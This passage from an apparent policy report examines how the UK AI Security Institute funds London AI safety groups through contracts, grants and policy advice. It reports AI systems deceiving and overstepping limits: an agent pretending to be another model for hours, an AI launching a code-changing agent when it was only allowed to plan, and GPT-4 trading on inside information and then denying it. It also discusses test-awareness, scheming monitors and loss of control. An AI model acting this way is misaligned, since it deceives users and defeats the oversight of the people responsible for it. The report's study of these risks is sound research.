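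Errors in DSIT's entries make contracts harder to find. DSIT titled the Prolific contract "5000000", filed the first Rethink Priorities award under surveillance systems with the supplier's name misspelled, and once listed Trail of Bits as based in London. It also recorded an award date for Gray Swan's contract that was twenty days after it published the award (DSIT, 2024). A search by supplier or subject could easily miss some of these entries, and others like them may still be undiscovered.

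When DSIT publishes the contract itself, it removes the prices and officials' names. *Framework Award Form* (2023), the document for Trail of Bits' £406,100 contract, gives only the project's title as the description of what the company had to deliver.

No award notice from 2023 has been found for RAND or ARC Evals, two of the Frontier AI Taskforce's partners. They may have worked unpaid, or DSIT may have failed to publish the awards. Three other partners, Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, have entries on the registers, and IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (October 2023) described their arrangements with the Taskforce as contracts.

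The main reason for caution about 2026 is that DSIT has published some award notices late. It published Smarter Society's award almost a year after making it and Rethink Priorities' first award ten months late. Both contracts, and SpecOpsInc's, had already ended when their notices appeared. If DSIT and its successors are as slow this time, some contracts that AISI signed in 2026 will not become public until well into 2027.

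## Grants and jointly funded research programmes

AISI also supports outside research through grants, which the contract registers do not cover. Its largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Other governments, charities and AI developers also pay into it.

### How the terms differ from a contract

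UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, distinguishes the project's grants from contracts and unrestricted gifts. Recipients sign a funding agreement, typically on non-negotiable terms, that includes milestones and reports. They may not spend the money on lobbying.

The table compares these terms with those of RAND Europe's contract to study AI in critical infrastructure. It also includes a contract that ARIA advertised in its *Request for Proposal* (2026) for an online arena to test whether AI agents can deal with one another securely.

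| | RAND Europe's contract | Alignment Project grant | ARIA's arena contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question | AISI, though RAND Europe proposed the method | The recipient, within AISI's research agenda | ARIA, with the supplier's help on design |
| Who owns the result | The government | The recipient, with a free licence for the funders | New code is open source by default, and the supplier keeps its older tools |
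| Who decides on publication | The government | The recipient, unless the funder sets restrictions | ARIA, which plans to make all results public at some point |
| Payment | On delivery of agreed items | Monthly in arrears, after progress reports | Costs in arrears |

A grant is better for the recipient on ownership. A nonprofit that builds a testing tool with Alignment Project money can keep developing it and sell services based on it. The funders get a worldwide licence that they can pass on to others, but this does not stop the recipient from using its own work.

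The right to publish is less secure. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and the funding source, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Some recipients still have a lot of freedom. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, which won a grant to study whether AI models can tell when they are being tested, plans to release its results as open source.

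Payment in arrears is harder on small organisations than on universities. If a nonprofit wins £300,000 for a year's work and AISI pays the £25,000 for each month a month after it ends, the nonprofit will need about £50,000 of its own to cover salaries in the meantime. AISI may make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

### The Alignment Project from agenda to award

UK AISI began by writing the research agenda. Its *Our priority research areas* sets out two challenges. One is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, which researchers call AI control. The other is to design systems that do not try. UK AISI wanted to change what people worked on, and told alignment researchers in a post introducing the agenda that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates".

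The call opened on 30 July 2025 to universities, nonprofits and companies in any country. Applicants had to submit an expression of interest by 10 September, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. AISI researchers known as research sponsors judged these on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and a proposal had to meet all five criteria. Applicants would hear the result a week after the deadline, according to the timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

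Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, who could advise on its aims, methods and budget. To avoid favouritism, the sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the proposals. A selection board made the final decisions.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that more than 800 applications had arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At least 94% of the rejections therefore came at the first stage, where AISI's researchers reviewed the proposals. The independent panel saw only proposals that AISI staff had selected and helped to improve.

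Awards normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients may also get cloud computing credits and discuss their work with an AISI researcher, typically in monthly calls. The fund started with £15 million and had reached £27 million by the time of the awards, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, though part of that may be computing credits instead of cash.

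AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, and those in the programme as a whole six to 24 months. Four months is very short for basic research, but the ELLIS Institute received two years' funding for five full-time researchers.

A second round was due to open in summer 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but it did not open as planned. By August, UK AISI had stated on the homepage of *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, but said it expected to offer other academic grants.

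### Who received the grants

The 60 projects span eight countries. AISI's announcement featured three, none of them in London. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system designed to explain its reasoning and avoid pursuing goals of its own. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable.

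Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects. One is a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and the other concerns the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. With the Tübingen project, that makes six projects led by foreign universities, research institutes or, in LawZero's case, a nonprofit. Press offices favour famous names, so these six well-publicised projects are a poor sample of the 60, and London safety nonprofits could still have projects among the other 54.

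However, the fund's design gave those nonprofits no advantage. AISI had no preference for British applicants and was trying to attract mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists who had never worked on alignment. A London group that specialised in testing models had to compete with those researchers on questions closer to their fields than to its own.

Companies could also apply to the fund, but AISI told them to expect venture capital. Faculty or Advai would therefore have had to give an investor a share of the company in return for support that a university received as a grant.

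Subsidy law also complicates funding for groups that do both kinds of work. An organisation that sells goods or services in a market may count as an "enterprise", and AISI could turn it down if it had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years. The limit generally doesn't apply to nonprofits, but a nonprofit that regularly sells evaluations might need legal advice on whether it counts as an enterprise.

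### The Challenge Fund and the systemic safety grants

AISI had run two smaller schemes before the Alignment Project. The first, the systemic safety grants, opened on 15 October 2024 and funded research on how AI affects the systems around it, such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Until then, AISI had concentrated on the models themselves. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the scheme had an initial £4 million, rising to £8.5 million later, with up to £200,000 for each project. AISI ran it with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both public funding bodies. On 3 April 2025 AISI announced 20 recipients, the number that £4 million would support at the maximum grant.

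AISI opened the £5 million Challenge Fund a month before it announced those recipients. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. Like the Alignment Project, it uses an expression of interest, a research sponsor and payment in arrears, but shortlisted applicants typically have two weeks instead of four to develop a full proposal. UK AISI's *Grants* invites applications from universities and nonprofits, which excludes Faculty and Advai.

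The Challenge Fund suits London's safety nonprofits better than the Alignment Project does. It covers misuse, attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in safeguards, and these topics are close to the work AISI buys under contract. AISI also told applicants that it might use their research to test real models. The evaluation fund that Smarter Society managed for AISI had a similar purpose, but it was a contract. It is unclear how much of the Challenge Fund or the systemic safety money reached London nonprofits.

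### ARIA's programmes

ARIA contributes to the Alignment Project and runs its own safety programmes. One of them, Scaling Trust, has a budget of £49.8 million. AISI's three grant schemes have about £40 million between them, part of which comes from other funders.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists another programme, Safeguarded AI, which funds experts in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). It also funds work in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and on how safeguarded AI would fit into society. Little of this resembles the usual work of the six main London suppliers, so the programme is unlikely to be a major source of money for them.

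Scaling Trust is closer to their skills. ARIA wants to make it safe for AI agents that work for different people to deal with each other, for example when they negotiate a purchase. The programme funds basic research, software tools and the arena, for which ARIA has set aside about £10 million over three years. Agents in the arena will score points for completing a task and for keeping security rules, such as not leaking certain data. Other agents will take part only to try to make them break the rules. ARIA's tentative plan included £250,000 in prizes every quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season.

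ARIA required the arena's builder to have a base in Britain or commit to setting one up, and wanted experience with AI benchmarks or security challenges. Apollo, Faculty and Advai all test AI systems, so the arena suited them better than an Alignment Project grant. But ARIA also invited bids from universities, consultancies and developers. The supplier would have a say in design and scoring but could not set the programme's research agenda, because ARIA kept control over which challenges the arena would run.

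### Developers' money in a government fund

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21% of the project's total funding and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. AISI and the government did not say how much the other companies contributed, so the AI developers' combined share is probably higher than 21%.

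In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explained the payment by arguing that outside researchers should explore ideas that do not fit any company's plans, in case today's alignment methods stop working. It also wrote that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed AISI to fund more projects that had already been vetted. The dates support this, because AISI published its agenda almost seven months before OpenAI announced its contribution, and full applications were due four months before the announcement.

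The rules would allow contributors a larger role. AISI's application guidance states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". It does not explain whether a low score from one funder could cause a project to be rejected or would only mean that another funder had to pay for it. A developer could use this provision to avoid funding research that might embarrass it. There is no evidence that any developer has done so, but the published rules do not prevent it.

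Contributors could also affect what happens after an award. Publication restrictions may vary with the source of the money, and the recipient signs its funding agreement with "the funder(s)", who may include organisations other than AISI. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, helps to administer OpenAI's contribution. The general rules leave much open, so a recipient would have to check its own agreement to find out how free it is.

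People connected to developers can influence the agenda without their employers paying anything. UK AISI lists seven expert advisers who "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One is Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, which is not among the contributors. Another is Bengio, who founded LawZero, which received one of the grants. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the advisers' published role does not include choosing awards, but AISI should still say how it handled the LawZero grant.

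Developer money matters less here than it would in model testing, because most of these grants do not pay anyone to judge a particular company's product. A Stanford mathematician, for example, has little reason to change a theorem to suit OpenAI. The Tübingen project is more sensitive because it could show that models behave well only when they recognise a test, which would make both developers' and AISI's safety results less convincing.

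AISI has more to lose than the recipients. It needs OpenAI's voluntary cooperation to test models before release, and OpenAI has provided at least a fifth of AISI's largest grant fund. AISI could lose both if it evaluated OpenAI's models harshly. The financial risk is small while no second round is planned, but it would grow if AISI came to rely on developers for regular contributions.

London groups can also receive industry money without going through AISI. The *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists Apollo among 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million. Apollo's project was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Unlike that fund, the Alignment Project at least puts a public body and its reviewers between the companies and the researchers.

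### How much freedom a grant gives

Grants leave recipients freer than contracts, even when AISI writes the list of questions. The Alignment Project accepted theoretical, experimental and non-technical proposals, and AISI was open to subjects outside its priority areas. LawZero could get funding for its own approach to safe AI, whereas RAND Europe had no such choice of subject.

The list still matters because applicants had to pass the relevance test, and AISI's researchers, who knew the agenda best, decided who got through the first round. The ELLIS Institute's announcement matches its project to six of AISI's priority areas, which suggests that applicants attend to them carefully. The Challenge Fund also asks for research that would not happen without its money. This avoids paying for work that someone else would have funded, but it also means that successful applicants are, by design,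 doing something different from what they would otherwise have done.

How much AISI's agenda constrains a grant recipient depends on the recipient's other income. A professor with a permanent salary can propose one project that fits the agenda and continue their other work. A London nonprofit that needs the grant to pay its staff will be more tempted to build its whole programme around the agenda. It is also unlikely to win a grant, since fewer than one in 13 applicants to the Alignment Project succeeded.

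Grants may be less useful than contracts for sustaining an independent AI safety nonprofit. Pattern Labs won three AISI contracts in 2024, and each gave it a chance to show that it could handle the next. The Alignment Project's recipients had more say over their research, but by the following summer there was no second round for them to apply to.

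## Policy research, advice and the movement of staff

London's safety groups also advise the government. Much of this advice does not appear in any register of contracts or grants because the groups provide it at their own expense, hoping to influence policy.

| Form of advice | Who normally pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research report | The government, through a contract or grant, or the group's donors | A study of AI deception by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) |
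| Reply to a consultation | The group | Apollo's answers to official requests for information |
| Private briefing | Usually the group | Apollo's meetings with MPs and peers |
| Demonstration | Either side | Apollo's insider-trading test, shown at Bletchley |
| Advisory post | The government, if the post is paid | Jade Leung's work for the prime minister |
| Secondment (a temporary loan of staff) | The home organisation, the government or both | The Collective Intelligence Project's founders, on loan to the Taskforce |

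Officials contracted RAND Europe and Frontier Economics for policy research, but the published contract awards include no policy research by a London safety nonprofit.

### CLTR's study of deceptive AI

CLTR received government money for policy research through a grant. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) thank AISI's Challenge Fund for funding both the report and the prototype "observatory" behind it. The fund usually grants between £50,000 and £200,000, so this grant was probably in that range.

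CLTR wanted to know whether AI systems scheme in ordinary use. Most earlier evidence came from laboratory tests, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A test that pushes a model towards bad behaviour also shows only that the model is capable of it, not that it tends to behave that way.

The team searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. A language model scored the posts from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and the team instructed it to assume an ordinary error when the evidence was unclear. Of the 183,420 posts that passed an initial screen, 895 scored 5 or more. Many described the same event (112 concerned one case of deleted emails), so the team merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026.

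In one incident, a user asked an AI agent to start another company's model, and the agent failed to do so, then pretended to be that model for seven hours. In another, Google's Gemini was only supposed to make plans, but reportedly launched a second agent with permission to change the code. None of the incidents was catastrophic or scored 9.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Wider use of AI agents might explain it, since companies released several popular ones in those months. CLTR could not calculate a rate because it did not know how many conversations had gone normally. Scheming is also hard to tell from incompetence, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some of the worst losses, such as deleted databases, may have been plain mistakes.

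The study, which AISI paid for, recommended that developers, researchers and AI safety institutes such as AISI invest more in monitoring like CLTR's. Ministers who read this recommendation should know that CLTR could benefit from it. It may still be right, since the main public database of AI incidents had captured only a small fraction of what CLTR found.

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported in August that the observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The study's average was about 140 a month. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) also describes the observatory as AISI-funded. By then the observatory was calling on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves.

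No British policy can yet be traced to the study. In a parliamentary answer of 5 March, Narayan said that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI, and he pointed to AISI's research on the problem (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But he was writing a week before CLTR finished collecting its data. In November the Commons committee was still warning that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee disclosure of incidents.

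CLTR has also published advice on preparing for AI security incidents and on Britain's role in international AI governance, both listed on Longterm Wiki. It is unclear whether the government funded any of that work.

### Apollo's demonstration and briefings

Apollo's best-known demonstration for the British government was at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its researchers had set up OpenAI's GPT-4 as a trader at a fictional investment firm. The model received a tip from a colleague about a coming merger and acknowledged that it should not trade on it. Under pressure to improve the firm's results, it bought the shares anyway, then denied having used inside information.

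Members of the Taskforce presented the demonstration. The registers list no award to Apollo, so it is unclear whether the government paid for the work. The demonstration's effect on policy is also uncertain. Sunak had announced plans for AISI the week before the summit, so the presentation at Bletchley cannot have prompted that decision.

A demonstration like this can make a risk vivid to a minister who wouldn't read a technical paper. It can also mislead, because the audience sees one striking result from a situation designed to encourage the model to misbehave. CLTR later tried to avoid this weakness of laboratory tests.

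Apollo has continued to advise governments in private. Apollo Research's *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes private demonstrations, and written and spoken advice on request, on subjects such as scheming and how to monitor AI incidents. Apollo had met AISI, MPs, members of the House of Lords, and officials from the European Union and several American agencies. The overview does not describe any of this as paid work.

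At an AISI conference, Apollo presented a proposal for developers to tell selected government bodies about "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model would need before it could do something dangerous. These reports would give officials early warning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025) gives policymakers practical advice on preparing for AI that escapes human control.

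Apollo says its evaluations research informed its contributions to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to several American bills. It does not mention any British law or policy in this context, although it is a London organisation and AISI was one of its earliest government contacts.

### GovAI's proposal for a regulator

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, opened a new London office in 2025. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers received a growing number of requests for expert input from government bodies about public policy and from AI companies about their safety policies. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025.

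GovAI's main 2025 report on British policy traced the history of Britain's approach to AI and proposed a flexible regulator for the development of advanced systems, which the government has not set up. GovAI names no government client for the report, and its director thanks donors for making GovAI's work possible.

GovAI's proposal would change British policy far more than CLTR's, and there is no sign that the government paid for it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference isn't surprising, because AISI's grants pay for research on AI security and are unlikely to fund the design of a new regulator.

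### The attempt to build an assurance market

DSIT has also tried to help AI testers find customers outside government. AI assurance covers much more than the dangers of the most advanced models. For example, a hospital might pay an outside firm to check a diagnostic tool before buying it.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which DSIT published in September 2025, estimated that 524 companies worked in the British assurance market, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. DSIT thought this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI were removed. Third-party firms, which check other organisations' systems, made up a relatively small part of the market.

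Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the 12,500 jobs and the £1 billion to their "organic ecosystem" around AISI. However, DSIT's figures cover the whole British market and do not show how much of it is due to AISI. They also give the year of DSIT's forecast as 2030 instead of 2035.

DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance. It could support certifying individual assessors, certifying particular methods such as bias audits, or accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals because it thought the market was not ready for the other two. Starting with individuals also spares small firms some expense. DSIT noted that certification under one international cybersecurity scheme took six months to a year on average, and that the cost put many firms off.

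Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UKAS, the national accreditation service, certify testers of AI in sensitive infrastructure, which would go well beyond what DSIT has agreed to do. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A buyer could learn little from such a certificate about whether a testing firm could find a dangerous capability.

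Progress on the roadmap has been slow. An AI Assurance Consortium launched in June 2026, nine months after DSIT promised one. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry group. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) lists three tasks for the consortium's first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients. All three were still in progress in September, according to *One year on* (techUK, 2026).

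The third task addresses one of the market's biggest problems. Assurance firms told DSIT that they lacked access to information about the systems they were checking, and clients may withhold it to protect commercial secrets. DSIT promised best-practice guidelines and said it would look for ways to put them into effect later. For now, commercial assessors, much like AISI, can examine only what a company agrees to show them.

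The roadmap's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is more relevant to London's safety groups, because it is meant for new ways of identifying and reducing the risks of highly capable AI systems. DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026. In July, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the awards in the future tense, and in September techUK planned to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The first round therefore seems to be several months late. The fund is also small, at only slightly more than the £10 million combined face value of AISI's two largest contracts.

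The National Physical Laboratory has launched the Centre for AI Measurement, which techUK describes as a way to meet the fund's objectives. It is unclear whether the centre will use some of the £11 million, which would leave less for outside applicants.

Some of the roadmap's ideas resemble Apollo Research's earlier advice. *Our current policy positions*, which Apollo wrote before AISI changed its name in February 2025, called for a code of conduct for evaluators and eventual certification of third-party evaluators. DSIT later adopted similar aims for assurance professionals. Apollo's influence is uncertain, because BCS had also called for professional registration and DSIT had consulted firms and regulators at several roundtables. As an evaluator, Apollo also stood to gain from a stronger market.

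*Going Pro?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's paper on making assurance a profession, was on the reading list for techUK's September summit on the roadmap. Those billed for the summit included an Ada researcher, Advai's chief executive and the government's head of AI assurance.

### Buyers outside DSIT

There is little public evidence of what the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) buy from London's AI safety groups. Advai has defence customers, but it is unclear how much they pay or what share of its income they provide. The other London groups may also have defence customers.

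AISI names the NCSC, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research among its partners. They help it understand existing threats, which is evidence that they share knowledge with AISI but not that they buy work from London groups. Defence and intelligence bodies also have good reasons to keep some contracts secret, so a lack of published notices would be weaker evidence that no contracts exist than it is for AISI.

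The Cabinet Office will be difficult to track for another reason. As it takes over from DSIT as AISI's host, AISI's contracts should begin to appear under its name. A sudden rise in its spending on AI evaluations could then reflect the transfer rather than a new customer for London groups.

### Who moves between AISI and outside groups

AISI says its technical staff have worked in industry, academic and nonprofit labs, and that its policy and operations staff include people from Downing Street and the national security community. This description is too general to show how many came from London's safety groups.

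GovAI's programmes are better evidence of a regular route into AISI. A record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025, when it ran groups in both London and Washington for the first time. Alumni of its programmes went on that year to organisations including AISI, Google DeepMind and the US Senate.

Leung's career links policy research, industry and government. She was head of research at GovAI, then led OpenAI's governance team, and later became AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office announced that she would leave both full-time government roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She kept advisory roles in government and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

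Movement out of AISI is harder to trace, and it is unclear how many former staff now work for London's safety groups. Peter Wallich, formerly of AISI, now works for Constellation, an American AI safety nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, worked on defence and security in government for more than a decade, but he co-founded Advai in 2020, before AISI existed.

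Secondments are a temporary version of the same exchange. They give the government skills it would struggle to hire. People on loan also learn what officials want and how they make decisions, which helps their organisation when they return.

### Expertise and shared assumptions

Outside groups gave the government expertise it badly lacked in 2023, and they can stay with a subject for years while ministers and officials change jobs. Shared tools make it easier for staff to move between employers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that British firms would benefit from being able to hire people who already know AISI's Inspect software.

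Advisers and officials may come to share assumptions and treat their agreement as independent confirmation. On loss of control, for example, AISI does its own research, funds outside research on alignment and pays for CLTR's observatory, while Apollo briefs politicians. When Narayan told Parliament that many experts took the risk seriously, he was probably relying in part on people whom AISI employed or funded. A minister who heard the same warning from AISI, CLTR and Apollo would have good reason to listen, but should not count it as three independent opinions.

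CLTR's study is some evidence against this worry, because CLTR used AISI's money to publish a list of weaknesses in tests like those that AISI and Apollo run. But CLTR did not question whether loss of control deserved so much attention, and a group that doubted this would have been less likely to propose such a study.

Ministers can partly correct for this by also consulting groups that start from different problems and have other funders, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

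## Whether government demand turned these groups towards testing and policy

AISI wanted to change what outside researchers worked on. It hired Capgemini partly to stimulate the safety research market (Contracts Finder, 2025), and one stated aim of AISI's *Our Research Agenda* is to "galvanise other research bodies around this work". London's safety groups now do a great deal of testing and policy work, but AISI's intentions are poor evidence that it caused this, because the groups might have done the same work anyway.

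### What would count as evidence

Government demand may have led a group to take up testing or policy work that it would not otherwise have done, or it may have expanded work the group was already doing.

| Evidence | If government created the work | If government enlarged existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The group starts testing or advising after officials ask for it | The group planned the work earlier and does more of it afterwards |
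| Share of income | Government pays for much of the group's budget | Government may pay for only a small part |
| Dropped research | Other research shrinks soon after a government contract begins | Other research continues, or ends for unrelated reasons |
| Similar groups | Groups without British contracts do much less testing | Those groups also test, using other people's money |

Apollo is the best case to examine because it wrote down its plans before it had any known tie to the government and later published candid accounts of how they had gone. It also did a large amount of interpretability research, which its AISI contract is not known to have paid for. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, whereas behavioural evaluations test only what the model does.

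### Apollo's founding plan

Apollo Research announced itself at the end of May 2023 with a team of eight. It planned to build behavioural tests for deception, do basic research on interpretability, and advise policymakers.

The tests were to divide deception into parts that were easier and safer to measure. For example, Apollo might check separately whether a model had goals, could reason about how to reach them, and understood its own situation. Apollo expected that sufficiently capable models would one day fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would also need interpretability, which means looking inside the models. But it thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models. It was working on two interpretability techniques and planned to scale up the experiments quickly to decide whether to commit more to the techniques or drop them.

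Apollo's policy plans were just as explicit. It wanted to use controlled demonstrations to show lawmakers what models could do, and to help draft rules for auditing AI. Its insider-trading demonstration at Bletchley five months later closely fits the first of these plans.

So the testing and the policy work both came before the partnership with the Taskforce. The government had set up the Taskforce in April, about a month before Apollo's announcement, and the founders could have been anticipating the government as a customer. But the announcement mentions neither the Taskforce nor any other British body, and Apollo hoped to audit AI companies' models. Apollo would have preferred to be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money, and was wary of the incentives that selling audits would create.

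In August 2023 Apollo Research was recruiting for both research teams. It hoped to make one to three offers for interpretability roles, depending on funding and the candidates.

The safety field also influenced the government. On 11 October 2023 Apollo Research published *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce*, 19 days before the Taskforce named Apollo as a partner. By then the Taskforce had hired people from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and its advisory board included Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, the "ARC" in ARC Evals. People who already believed in evaluations helped decide what the government would want. A close match between what AISI wanted and what Apollo could do is therefore weak evidence that AISI shaped Apollo.

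### The contract and Apollo's first year

In its first-year report, Apollo Research (2024) said that AISI had contracted it to develop deception evaluations. Apollo had received money from seven philanthropic sources and had two commercial contracts. It gave no amounts and did not name the customers, though AISI was presumably one. Apollo had also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, and advised a developer on the part of its safety policy that dealt with deception.

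The value of Apollo's contract may be on the public register under another organisation's name. Find Tender's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024) records a direct award of £155,012 on 15 February 2024 to Rethink Priorities, which was then Apollo's fiscal sponsor. DSIT justified the award by claiming that no other supplier could do the work, which fits a specialist team sponsored by Rethink Priorities better than it fits a general research nonprofit. The notice doesn't mention Apollo, and Rethink Priorities sponsored other projects, but this is probably Apollo's contract. The £27.8 million in awards counted earlier doesn't include this money, which is too small to change the shares much.

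If the contract was Apollo's, it was worth about $195,000 at the time. Apollo had estimated in 2023 that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year, so the award equalled about 14% of that shortfall and a smaller share of the whole budget, since Apollo already had some starting money. An award of this size might pay two researchers for a year, which is enough to influence their work but not to redirect the whole organisation. The official endorsement may have mattered more than the money to a group less than a year old, but that effect can't be measured.

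Apollo also did interpretability research while it worked for AISI, and published three papers on it in its first year. Two of them concerned the Local Interaction Basis, a method for describing a network's activity in terms of parts that interact as little as possible. The empirical results were mainly negative. Apollo concluded that it had tried the method on large models before it was sure of the results on small ones, and that developing a whole new framework in about nine months had been too ambitious. It had also kept its interpretability work private for six months, fearing that others might use it to make AI more capable, and had missed useful criticism as a result.

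None of these problems came from the government, but Apollo's shortage of money could have made it more responsive to paying customers. Its leaders spent much more time on fundraising than they had expected, and it lost some candidates to industry because it couldn't make firm offers quickly enough or match their salary expectations.

### Why the interpretability researchers left

By December 2024 Apollo had increased its interpretability research. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes three projects. The first was a new way of breaking neural networks down into parts. The second applied existing methods to detecting deception, and early results suggested that they were useful as one safeguard among several but unreliable alone. The third was a proposal, commissioned by a large philanthropic donor, for a programme to support the whole field.

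Apollo published two major interpretability papers in January 2025, about 15 months after the Taskforce announced their partnership, so if the government contract was pushing interpretability out, the effect was slow. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) presented the new method, which splits a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, into components. The components have to add up to the original network and be as simple as possible, and any one input should need only a few of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveyed the field for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

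Within the next few months, Lee Sharkey, Apollo's co-founder and head of interpretability, left for Goodfire, an American interpretability company. The host of the AXRP podcast introduced him as having recently made the move in *41* (2025), an episode of 3 June. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq went with him, so three of the five people who wrote the January paper on the new method were now at Goodfire.

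Sharkey explained the decision in an August 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. He said Apollo had decided it was better to "double down on the evals side of things", which left his team "a bit in the lurch", but that everyone had agreed it was the right step. He did not mention AISI or any other customer. His account is the most direct evidence available, though he was still somewhat involved with Apollo and spoke warmly of it, so he may have left out some disagreements.

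It does not explain why evaluations looked like the better choice. In the 2024 update, Apollo's most prominent work was for developers. It had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, was expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. It was also expanding its partnership with AISI, but the other five organisations listed were companies.

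Interpretability had no comparable set of customers. Apollo wanted to become an independent centre for it outside the AI companies and was looking for a large funder. It was still seeking long-term philanthropic commitments of at least a million a year. There is no public sign that a funder for the centre came forward before the team left. Goodfire, meanwhile, had raised $50 million. Sharkey agreed completely when the interviewer suggested that private capital could help the research grow in a way that Apollo's philanthropic funding might not.

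Apollo Research's founding plan gave interpretability and behavioural evaluations equal weight. *Evals Software Engineer*, its job advert from spring 2025, described the organisation's approach as behavioural evaluations and no longer gave interpretability an equal place. An advert for the evaluations team would naturally stress evaluations, but the description matches what Apollo had become.

### Policy work followed the lawmakers

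The claim that British demand turned Apollo towards policy is even weaker, because much of its early advice went abroad. In its first year it answered formal requests from the American standards agency NIST, two Singaporean bodies and a United Nations advisory group, and it visited officials and congressional staff in Washington. In the second half of 2024 its policy team focused on the EU's AI Act. It planned to spend more time on Britain and the United States in 2025, as policy in those countries became more concrete.

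That pattern does suggest that governments influence what Apollo's policy staff do. The staff go where officials are writing rules, whether or not anyone pays them to. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives greater interest from the American government as the reason for opening a Washington office. Britain still had no law on frontier AI in late 2026, so a policy team had fewer rules to work on there than in the EU.

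### What METR did without British contracts

METR, the Californian nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, is an example of an evaluation group that developed in a different market. In 2023 Apollo said that ARC Evals tested for a wider range of dangers than Apollo did and relied more on behavioural methods. ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the Taskforce named it as a partner.

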